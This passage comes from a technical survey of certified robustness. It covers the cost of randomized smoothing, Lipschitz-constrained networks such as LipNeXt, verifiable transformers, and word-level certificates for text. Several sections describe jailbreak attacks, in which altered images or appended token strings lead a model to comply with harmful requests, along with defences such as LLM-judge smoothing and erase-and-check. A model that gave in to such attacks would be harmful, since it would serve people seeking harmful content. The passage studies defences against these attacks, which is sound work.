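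Carlini and colleagues give the running time as 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, with 32 images processed together. This is probably the time for the whole group of 32, so a certificate with 10,000 noisy copies would take about eight minutes. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, it would take more than four hours. A later experiment supports the shorter estimate. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the same diffusion model on 1,000 noisy copies of each of 50 images. This took about an hour at most on a consumer graphics card, or at least 13 copies a second. At eight minutes each, certifying the 1,000 test images took roughly 130 GPU-hours for each value of σ.

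### Vision-language models and a judge

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues certified LLaVA 1.6, which has about 7 billion parameters, against attacks that alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They kept the text of the request fixed and added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, without using a denoiser. A second language model, Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, judged each free-text reply harmful or harmless, and each judgment counted as a vote. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 and the same judge, so each vote required running two models with about 20 billion parameters combined.

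Across 40 harmful requests, the share of harmless votes was usually close to 100%, and closer for Llama 3.2 than for LLaVA. These high shares are why the method works without noise training. A model that has learned to refuse a request apparently still refuses it when the picture is noisy. One request examined in detail got no certificate because LLaVA complied with it on most noisy copies of the picture, even without an attack.

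Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 halved the average certified radius and reduced certified accuracy, averaged over radii, by about 15%. On four A100 cards, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than six minutes. Using up to about 50 copies took hardly longer than the 1.6 seconds needed for a single reply, because the cards process that many replies in parallel. The team notes that this advantage may disappear in a commercial service, where other users' requests already fill the cards.

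They propose the same approach for robots that choose from a fixed list of commands, treating each command as a class. For open questions, they suggest having the judge group replies by meaning, comparing each new reply with earlier ones and either adding it to a matching group or starting a new one. The groups then depend on which replies came first, so the votes lack the independence that the confidence bound requires. An operator could avoid this by choosing one reference reply from a small first sample and then counting how many new replies match it.

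### When the judge is wrong

If we treat the model and the judge together as the base classifier, the proof holds even when the judge makes mistakes. The certificate then guarantees that the majority label stays "harmless", even if the replies are harmful. Seferis and colleagues offer a theorem aimed at the stronger conclusion that the replies are truly harmless.

Let p be the true share of harmless replies and q the share that the judge labels harmless. They assume that the judge errs with probability ε on every reply, in either direction. Then

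$$q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With q = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the true share is 0.75. It is higher than q because most replies are harmless, so a judge that errs equally often on both kinds mislabels more harmless replies than harmful ones. The team therefore concludes that any judge with an error rate below one half is good enough, and that the operator can use q directly without knowing ε.

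The conclusion fails if the judge errs more often in one direction. Suppose that 50 of 100 replies are harmless and 50 are harmful, and that the judge misses 40% of the harmful ones but never mislabels a harmless one. It labels all 50 harmless replies and 20 harmful ones as harmless, so q is 0.7. Its overall error rate is 20%, well below one half. At σ = 0.5 the theorem allows a certified radius of 0.26, but the true vote is a tie, which supports no radius. A judge tuned to avoid false alarms could err this way.

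A repair is possible if the operator knows a limit m on the share of harmful replies that the judge misses. The judge then flags at least a share 1 − m of the harmful replies, so

$$1-p\ \le\ \frac{1-q}{1-m}.$$

This needs no assumption about false alarms. In the example, the harmful share is at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is exactly right. When votes are nearly unanimous, the correction reduces the certified radius only slightly. After 10,000 votes for "harmless", the radius falls from 1.60 to 1.58 if the judge may miss 10% of harmful replies, and to 1.52 if it may miss 40%.

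m is hard to measure because it has to hold for the harmful replies that this model gives to noisy copies of this image, and the judge's general accuracy doesn't establish that. If the judge always misses some kind of harmful reply, m is close to 1 for an input that provokes it, and a unanimous vote proves nothing. Measuring m also requires people to label harmful replies, which are rare by design.

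### Getting by with fewer queries

Seferis and colleagues also give a formula for how much radius an operator loses by taking fewer copies. With n copies, the average certified radius is roughly

$$1-\frac{1.64\,z_\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

times what infinitely many copies would give, where z_α is about 3.3 for α = 0.001. This comes to 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000, in good agreement with their measurements on average. They state that it holds for single inputs as well, but there it is much less accurate, because the constant 1.64 averages over quite different cases. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, 100 copies keep about 59% of the radius. If 70% agree, they keep only about a fifth. The formula is useful for planning a test on many inputs but not for predicting one certificate.

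An operator who needs only a particular radius, not the largest possible, can often stop early. If every copy gets the same answer, certifying a radius of 1σ at α = 0.001 takes 40 copies, 2σ takes about 300 and 3σ about 5,100. Inputs near the threshold need the most copies. A radius of 1σ requires a true share of 84.1%, and if the true share is 86%, even 3,000 copies give only about an even chance of a certificate.

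With the confidence sequences described earlier, the operator can send copies until the lower bound passes the required share or clearly won't. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Voracek's 2024 version cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 seconds to 24.9. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 stayed about the same, 45.6% against 45.4%. An older method that chooses the number of copies separately for each input saved only about a tenth of the time and lowered certified accuracy to 41.0%.

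Lin and colleagues mention a 2023 method, incremental randomized smoothing, that reuses old certificates to save queries when certifying a modified model. If the old and new models disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new model's vote share is at least the old one's minus ζ. Suppose an operator has certified a share of 97.7%, which gives a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5, and then compresses the model. If the two versions agree on all of 1,000 new noisy copies, ζ is at most 0.7%, and the new model keeps a radius of about 0.94. The two failure probabilities add up, to 0.002 if each is 0.001. The method saves queries because a share near zero takes fewer samples to bound tightly than a share near one half. It doesn't help when retraining changes a model so much that it often disagrees with the old version.

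Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean input instead of on many noisy copies. It also computes the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in each pixel. From these it derives an approximate distribution of the noisy outputs, draws 100,000 samples from it with almost no computation, and applies the usual confidence bound. The time per ImageNet image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, one network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

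The result is not a certificate in the sense used here, because the confidence bound accounts for sampling error in the approximate distribution but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour. Drawing more samples does not reduce this difference. The Jacobian describes the network very close to the input, whereas at σ = 0.5 the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image lie about 194 away. For example, suppose a classifier on one-dimensional inputs has constant scores within 0.1 of the input and gives a different answer everywhere else. The Jacobian is zero, so the approximation treats noise as having no effect, but at σ = 0.5 only 16% of noisy copies get the original answer.

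Lin and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on their certificates. On ImageNet, with a network trained only on clean images, direct sampling gave a certified accuracy of 0.4% at radius zero, which means that sampling almost never confirmed a majority for the correct class. They reported 67.0% for their method. They do not say whether both figures come from the same network, but if so, most of the method's certificates are false. The method also needs the network's weights, so it does not work with only black-box access.

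Another shortcut in Lin and colleagues' comparison trains a small extra model to predict the vote counts. It took 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image after 180 to 190 hours of preparation, and they point out that it has no formal guarantee.

Lai and colleagues instead spread the computation for the noisy copies over many uses. They work with CLIP, a foundation model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, and build a classifier from a few labelled example images per class. Unlike in the rest of this section, the attacker tampers with these examples rather than the image to be classified. In one variant, the attacker may change up to T examples, each by an ℓ2 distance of at most r.

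To limit the damage, they smooth the encoder, the part of CLIP that produces the vectors. They average the vectors of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and a theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of that average by √(2/π)/σ if each vector has length 1. With σ = 1.0 the bound is 0.80, so changing an example by r = 0.1 moves its smoothed vector by at most 0.08, regardless of the encoder's internals. The encoder stays frozen, and the operator can compute the examples' smoothed vectors once and reuse them for every later image.

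Lai and colleagues used ten examples for each of five classes from an ImageNet subset, with a diffusion model as denoiser, and certified 24 of 50 test images (48%) against 7 altered examples. Without the denoiser, they certified 8%. Methods that allow the attacker to change an example without limit certified none. But denoising depends on a diffusion model that suits the images. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small images, they had to train their own, and adding it lowered accuracy without an attack from 76% to 68%.

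Their bounds treat the average over 1,000 copies as exact. For vectors of length 1, the typical error of such an average can be as large as 0.03, more than a third of the 0.08 they allow for the attack. A strict certificate would have to add this error, or use more copies to shrink it.

### The price of a certificate from a paid service

An operator who can reach a model only through a paid service buys every noisy copy. Providers charge by the token, so the bill depends on a few assumptions. Suppose that an image takes 1,000 tokens, the question 100 and a one-word answer 10, and that the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, not any provider's price list. One query costs about a third of a cent, and 10,000 queries use 11 million input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens:

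$$11\times\$3+0.1\times\$15=\$34.50.$$

Each extra dollar per million input tokens adds $11 to the cost of certifying one image. Certifying 1,000 test images, as Carlini and colleagues did, would cost $34,500. In ordinary use, an answer decided by a vote over 100 copies costs 35 cents.

Free-text replies cost more. A certificate with 10,000 copies costs about $90 if each reply is 300 tokens long and a judge at the same prices reads 400 tokens per reply. If the model also generates 1,000 billed tokens of reasoning before each reply, the cost rises by another $150.

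The radius affects the cost even more than the price per token does. For one-word answers at σ = 0.5, if all copies agree, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes 40 copies and costs 14 cents. A radius of 1.0 costs about $1, and a radius of 1.5 about $18. A radius of 2.0 takes about 220,000 copies and costs about $760.

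## Can a network be redesigned so that a deterministic certificate stays cheap at scale?

Smoothing and white-box verification both take the network as given. Smoothing then needs many queries, while white-box verification produces bounds that loosen with every layer. Some researchers instead design the network so that a single ordinary forward pass yields both the answer and a proof that no small change to the input can alter it.

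### One pass, one radius

These networks have a Lipschitz constant L that the designer fixes in advance. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance d, the list of class scores moves by at most L·d. An attacker has to close the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other equally, and a movement of length L·d split like this closes the gap by √2·L·d. The answer therefore stays the same within the radius

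$$R=\frac{F_{\text{top}}-F_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. The margin between the top two scores is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.57, the distance at which the worst possible change to the input would bring both scores to 1.6. If L were 10, the certified radius would be only 0.057.

A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is small. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Lipschitz Thinking* with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but an attack within a distance of about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. For a network with L = 1, the certified radius was 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

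Designers bound L for a whole network from above by multiplying the constants of its layers. A weight matrix's constant is the most it can stretch any vector. The product is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. Twenty such pairs would give a bound of about a trillion for a network whose true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector.

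Fixing L at 1 gives useful certificates only if training also widens the margins. Dividing all scores by 10 turns a network with L = 10 into one with L = 1, but it also shrinks every margin tenfold, so the certified radii stay the same. A common loss function penalizes the network until the correct class leads by √2·L·ε, the margin that certifies a radius of ε.

In principle, at least with two classes, a network constrained to a Lipschitz constant of 1 could be as accurate as any other and have exact certificates. For any decision rule, define a score equal to the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value at each input is the largest radius that can be certified there. Finding such a network by training is difficult.

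### Attention has no finite constant

Standard attention does not fit this scheme. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that it has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Two tokens are enough to see why. Let each be a single number, s and t, and let all weights be 1. The first token's output is a weighted average of s and t, with weights from a softmax over the scores s·s and s·t. At s = 0 both scores are zero, so the output is t/2. Increasing s slightly shifts weight toward t at a rate of t/4, and each unit of weight moves the output by t. Together with the direct effect of s, the slope is

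$$\frac{t^2}{4}+\frac12,$$

which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. No constant covers every t.

Real inputs are bounded because pixel values have a maximum, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with sequence length and the magnitude of the inputs. Layer normalization limits the size of the tokens entering attention, but it can also magnify differences between inputs. When a token's numbers are all nearly equal, the layer divides by roughly √ϵ, which magnifies differences up to 316 times at the common setting of ϵ = 10⁻⁵.

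Kim and colleagues proposed scoring each pair of tokens by the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. This makes attention Lipschitz on all inputs if queries and keys share one weight matrix. However, the bound on its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. For one head with 64-dimensional queries and 1,024 tokens, the bound is about 75 even if every weight matrix has norm 1. Multiplying the bounds of six such layers gives about 180 billion.

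LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, computes attention scores with cosine similarity and normalizes only by subtracting the mean. LipShiFT (2025) drops attention and mixes image patches by shifting numbers between them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and see Lipschitz attention as more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

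Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text while capping the norm of every weight matrix. They also removed layer normalization and changed the residual connections to take a weighted average of each block's input and output, because adding the two can double the Lipschitz constant at every block.

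With a cap of 1 on the weight norms, the whole model had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required raising the cap to 16, which increased the bound to 10²⁶⁴. A margin of 10 between the top two tokens would then certify a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the largest internal value observed was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, but a certificate can use only a proven bound.

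### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, avoids these problems by leaving out attention, convolutions and normalization layers. It represents an image as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each. Every operation in it has a Lipschitz constant of 1:

| Usual operation | Replacement in LipNeXt | Why distances cannot grow |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or convolution | Moving a quarter of the channels one position up, down, left or right | The numbers only change places |
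| Unconstrained weight matrices | Orthogonal matrices | Rotations and reflections preserve length |
| ReLU or GELU | Absolute value on three quarters of the channels | \|a\| and \|b\| are never further apart than a and b |
| Average pooling | Euclidean length of each channel across all positions | Two lengths differ by no more than the distance between the vectors |

Absolute values suit this design better than ReLU, which maps both −1 and −3 to 0 and so erases differences that a later layer could have used to build a margin. The shifts replace attention, since repeated shifts move information across the image. On CIFAR-10, a version without shifts classified 62.2% of images correctly, compared with 85.0% for the standard version.

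*LipNeXt* justifies its use of plain shifts with a theorem. It claims that a filter that slides one kernel over a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The published proof has a gap, because it relies on two facts, that the squares of the entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1, and the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both. The theorem is still true when the image is at least twice as wide as the kernel. In a distance-preserving filter, shifted copies of the kernel must be perpendicular to one another. If the kernel had more than one non-zero entry, one copy could be shifted until its first non-zero entry overlapped only the last non-zero entry of the other. The product of these two entries would then have to be zero, which is impossible.

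Orthogonal matrices are hard to train because ordinary training adds a small correction to each matrix, and the sum is no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods let the optimizer adjust free parameters and converted them into an orthogonal matrix at every step, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are accurate enough and add at most five matrix multiplications per update. Errors still accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training images) the optimizer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

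The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters. The table compares it on ImageNet with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet. The smaller radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels. The LipNeXt results at the two radii come from separately trained networks. All accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, radius 0.14 | Certified, radius 0.14 | Clean, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Minutes per epoch |
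|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | | | 10.5 |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | | | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 17.8 |

*LipNeXt* claims an advantage over prior work of 8 points at radius 1.0 and 3 points at the smaller radius. The 3-point advantage shrinks to half a point against BRONet trained with extra images from a diffusion model, and LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve with them. At radius 1.0, its certified accuracy of 22.4% is well below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues certified with denoised smoothing.

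On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy keeps rising with network size. At radius 1.0, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it by less than a percentage point. On smaller datasets, increasing size alone can lower certified accuracy. When the CIFAR-10 network grew from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra training images, certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%.

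The training times are for a machine with eight H100 GPUs. The 2-billion-parameter network takes about 2.4 GPU-hours per epoch, so even 400 epochs would take less than 1,000 GPU-hours. By the estimate in the previous section, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with denoised smoothing would take about 6,500 GPU-hours, though that estimate is for older GPUs.

*LipNeXt*'s second objection to smoothing, after the failure probability discussed earlier, is the number of passes each certificate needs. That number has limited most published smoothing tests to 1,000 images or fewer. A Lipschitz network could certify the whole validation set in 50,000 passes, which smoothing would use on just five images at 10,000 noisy copies each.

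Even a deterministic certificate depends on the software that computes L. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius on many of those images. Power iteration, a standard way to estimate a matrix's norm, is a common source of error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

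LipNeXt avoids power iteration but trains in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. If rounding left each matrix with a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the three matrix multiplications in each of 32 blocks could raise the network's Lipschitz constant to 1.10, making the stated radii 10% too large. An operator could guard against this by computing a reliable upper bound on each norm once, after training, and using the product of these bounds as L.

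### Transformers built for a solver

Another approach keeps the transformer but replaces the parts that an exact solver handles badly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced three such parts in models the size of GPT-2 small.

Sparsemax replaces softmax. It subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the outputs add up to one. For example, scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can treat each linear piece as a separate case.

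**GELU** becomes LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces.

Signed L1 BandNorm initially replaced layer normalization. It subtracts the mean, then keeps the sum of the positive values and the sum of the negative values within set limits, and needs no division or square root.

Somani no longer recommends BandNorm for large models, because it raised the loss more than the other replacements did. In one small model it also left the solver unable to decide 64 of 128 inputs for each of two tasks, although no input actually changed the model's answer. The revised method removes normalization after training. Over 5,000 further training steps, it replaces each standard deviation with a fixed number, which leaves a linear layer. The table gives the validation loss on web text, where lower is better:

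| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard components | 3.134 |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 |
| BandNorm only | 3.318 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalization removed | 3.206 |

Removing normalization accounted for only 0.009 of the loss, and sparsemax accounted for nearly all the rest. The query-key products remained, though, and the solver could not handle them at GPT-2's width of 768. Somani therefore replaced a chosen attention head with a fixed rule that selects tokens by their identity and position. The proof covers a small circuit that runs from the word embeddings through one feed-forward layer and the rule-based head to the output. The circuit only decides whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double, on a list of 1,280 prompts. All the checks took 67 seconds in total.

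The robustness part of this proof covers changes to the last internal vector, not to the input. It holds when every number in that vector changes by up to 0.01, and only a linear step separates the vector from the scores. The radius is again a margin divided by a sensitivity. Somani does not claim to verify the unmodified model. A similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, needed all 144 attention heads before the circuit was exact on new prompts, and Somani did not verify it at this scale.

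### Can existing foundation models be converted?

A Lipschitz certificate needs a proven constant for every layer, and the weights of an existing foundation model do not give a useful one. Replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one would change what the model computes, so the designer has to train a new network. Somani's removal of normalization is a partial exception because it took only a short extra training run, but the sparsemax and LeakyReLU versions were trained with those functions from the start.

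An operator could attach a Lipschitz classifier to a frozen foundation model, but the certificate would then cover changes to the model's internal features, not to the image. Covering changes to the image would also require a bound on the foundation model's layers, as smoothing with noise added at a deeper layer requires a bound on the layers before the noise.

Developers regularly train new foundation models, and a Lipschitz network would spread the computation for its certificates over every later use. The distance-to-boundary argument also suggests that certified networks need not be inaccurate. Their weak results may come from too little data and poor training methods. BEiT, the classifier behind the smoothing result, was pretrained on a larger collection of images, whereas LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* leaves training on large sets of captioned images to future work.

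The evidence so far is less encouraging. Even the largest LipNeXt is more than 30 points less accurate on ImageNet than the much smaller BEiT. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so steady gains need exponentially more data. Newhouse and colleagues found a harsher trade-off for language models.

Most Lipschitz certificates so far are for image classifiers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends them to networks that label every pixel, and Brau and colleagues mention a text classifier whose certified radius is measured in edits to the input. Generating text adds a difficulty that no choice of architecture removes. If "big" and "large" are equally good next words, an accurate model should give them nearly equal scores, so the margin between them and the certified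 radius for the chosen word are both close to zero.

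## What can be certified when the model reads and writes text?

An attacker can shift a pixel by one brightness level, but can change a sentence only by replacing, deleting or adding words. A ball of radius ε around a sentence therefore has no obvious meaning, and an operator cannot add Gaussian noise to a list of words.

White-box verifiers for transformers get around this with the balls around word embeddings described earlier. Liu and colleagues point out that a proof at radius ε also covers any synonym whose embedding lies that close. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so almost no point in the ball is a word. The verifier can therefore fail because of a point that nobody could type. If the radius is small, the ball may contain no word except the original, and the proof rules out no attack that a user could carry out. The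 proof also doesn't cover added or missing words, whatever the radius.

Other verifiers start from a list of synonyms for each word. They enclose the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in the smallest convex region that contains them, and carry bounds on this region through the network. Most points in the region still correspond to no word. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) add that these methods are hard to scale to models the size of BERT because they use interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds. SAFER, a 2020 smoothing method, works with BERT because it replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote over the model's predictions, but it also needs a synonym list. Attackers are not limited to such a list, and existing attack programs try up to 50 substitutes per word, generate substitutes with a language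 model, or misspell words.

Most certificates for text therefore count changed words or tokens, and some describe a random source of prompts instead:

| Method | What stays fixed | What may vary | What the certificate is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on embeddings | Number and order of words | Chosen embeddings, within a ball or synonym region | The network itself |
| Random masking | Number of words | Any r words, replaced by anything | A smoothed classifier |
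| Random deletion | Everything except r edits | Up to r insertions, deletions and replacements | A smoothed classifier |
| Erase-and-check | All tokens of a harmful prompt, in order | Up to d added tokens | A safety filter with a wrapper around it |
| Joint image and text smoothing | The filter's written policy | A few tokens, plus an ℓ2 change to the image | A smoothed safety filter |
| Sampling prompts | The distribution of prompts | The prompt drawn from it | The model's average behaviour on that distribution |
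| Bounding output probabilities | The prompt | The reply that the model samples | The model's behaviour on that one prompt |

### Hiding most of the words

Levine and Feizi (2019) derived the certificate for masking in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, originally for images. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, blanks out all but k randomly chosen pixels in each, and takes a vote. The same proof works for text if each copy keeps k of the n words and replaces the rest with a placeholder.

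Suppose an attacker replaces r words. A copy that keeps none of those r words looks the same whether it comes from the original text or the altered one, so the base classifier gives it the same answer. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k words out of n, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid the changed words. The share of copies that an attacker can influence is therefore

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

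In the worst case, the model assigns all of these copies to the winning class before the attack and none of them afterwards. The winning class's share then falls from p_A to p_A − Δ, and the class keeps its majority if p_A − Δ is above one half.

With 100 words and 10 kept, the probability of avoiding two changed words is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.81. Δ is then 0.19, and the winning class needs more than 69% of the votes. For other numbers of changed words:

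| Changed words | Copies that avoid all of them | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.600 |
| 2 | 80.9% | 0.691 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 0.773 |
| 4 | 65.2% | 0.848 |
| 5 | 58.4% | 0.916 |
| 6 | 52.2% | 0.978 |
| 7 | 46.7% | impossible |

With seven changed words, more than half of the copies contain at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. For six changed words, 307 unanimous copies are enough to certify it at a failure probability of 0.001, but no number of further copies will certify a seventh. In Gaussian smoothing, by contrast, extra queries always raise the maximum certifiable radius slightly. The only way to raise the limit here is to hide more words. Keeping 20 words allows at most three changes. Keeping 5 allows twelve, but the model then has to classify a 100-word text from five words.

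Some tasks tolerate this well. Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, and the smoothed classifier was still right about 97% of the time. For more than half of the images, they certified the answer against any change to 8 pixels. Zeng and colleagues applied masking to RoBERTa, a language model trained to guess hidden words, after further training on masked texts. They tested 1,000 texts each from AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and SST2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative:

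| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News median certified words | SST2 accuracy | SST2 median certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news article contains many clues to its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word. With 90% of the words hidden, the sentiment classifier does no better than guessing. Counting changed words is also a problem for sentiment, because a certificate for one changed word covers replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", which should change a good classifier's answer.

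The medians in this table are not strict worst-case bounds. Zeng and colleagues subtract βΔ from the vote share instead of Δ, where β is the share of the affected copies that voted for the winning class before the attack. This would be sound if they knew β for the words the attacker picks, but they estimate it for randomly chosen words, find that it is close to p_A, and use p_A in its place. An attacker can pick words with a higher β. Suppose a 100-word text contains five telling words, the model answers correctly whenever a copy includes at least one of them, and p_A is 0.88. Their formula gives 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.416 = 0.51, which certifies the prediction against changes to any five words. But an attacker who replaces the five telling words can flip the model's answer on every copy that includes one. The vote share then falls to 0.88 − 0.416 = 0.46, and the correct class loses.

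For an AG News article of average length (43 words) with 4 words kept, certifying robustness to changes in five words requires a vote share of 0.90 under the strict rule and 0.84 under the looser one. Zeng and colleagues also set the failure probability α to 0.05, fifty times the value Cohen and colleagues used for images, so sampling error alone could invalidate one certificate in twenty.

*MaskPure* (2024) uses the same estimate of β, so its median of two certified words on AG News has the same weakness. *RobustMask* (2025) extends masking from classifiers to models that rank texts. In self-denoised smoothing (Ji et al., 2024), the language model that classifies the text first fills in the hidden words. This step counts as part of the base classifier, as a denoiser does for images, so the proof does not change. Better guesses at the hidden words can raise p_A but not the six-word limit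 in the example above, which already assumes a perfect vote.

### Deleting words to cover insertions

Masking keeps the number of words constant, so its certificate does not cover attacks that add or remove words. Certificates based on edit distance do cover them. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to such edits by deleting random tokens from each copy of the input and joining the remaining tokens. The smoothing needs no random insertions, because deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text.

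Take the simplest case, in which each token disappears with a fixed probability ψ. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy of the original loses all r of them with probability ψ^r, and a copy of the altered text loses all r replacements with the same probability. What remains then has the same distribution in both cases, so the winning class keeps a vote share of at least

$$p_A-(1-\psi^{r}).$$

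With deletion smoothing at ψ = 0.9, certifying five replacements requires a vote share of 0.910 and certifying six requires 0.969, nearly the same as with masking. If the attacker only inserts r tokens, the winning class keeps a vote share of at least ψ^r·p_A, so certifying five insertions requires only 0.847. Certifying five deletions requires 0.705. Replacement is the worst case, so a proof for r replacements covers every mixture of r edits. Deletion smoothing covers a much larger set of attacks than masking for about the same vote share.

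A single deletion rate does not suit texts of very different lengths. A long article may still be usable after losing 95% of its tokens, but a short sentence would not be. Huang and colleagues raise the rate with length so that about the same number of tokens remains. If 10 tokens remain, the rate is 90% for a 100-token text and 97.5% for a 400-token text, and the limit on certifiable replacements rises from 6 to 27.

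A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because an attacker who adds tokens also changes the rate. Huang and colleagues show that the worst case still depends only on the vote share, the lengths of the two texts, and the length of the longest sequence of tokens that both contain in the same order. A program can therefore check every combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts instead of every possible text.

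They tested the method with RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam detection and unreliable news, using 4,000 copies per certificate. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy without an attack fell by at most two points. The median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to roughly five more edits. This is because, in a text of a few hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by between a million and ten million.

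### Filters that need only one alarm

The six-word limit in the masking example comes from majority voting. A safety filter can use a different rule because its operator mainly worries about attackers making harmful prompts look safe. Hardly anyone wants a safe prompt to look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry in a defence called erase-and-check, which protects language models against strings of extra tokens that attackers add to a harmful request to make the model comply.

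The defence sits between the user and the language model and uses any classifier that labels a prompt safe or harmful. For additions at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Check the whole prompt with the classifier.
2. Erase the last token and check what remains, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the classifier flags any of these versions, and safe only if it flags none.

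If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original prompt. If the classifier flags the original, erase-and-check must flag the altered prompt too, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The proof uses no vote share or failure probability.

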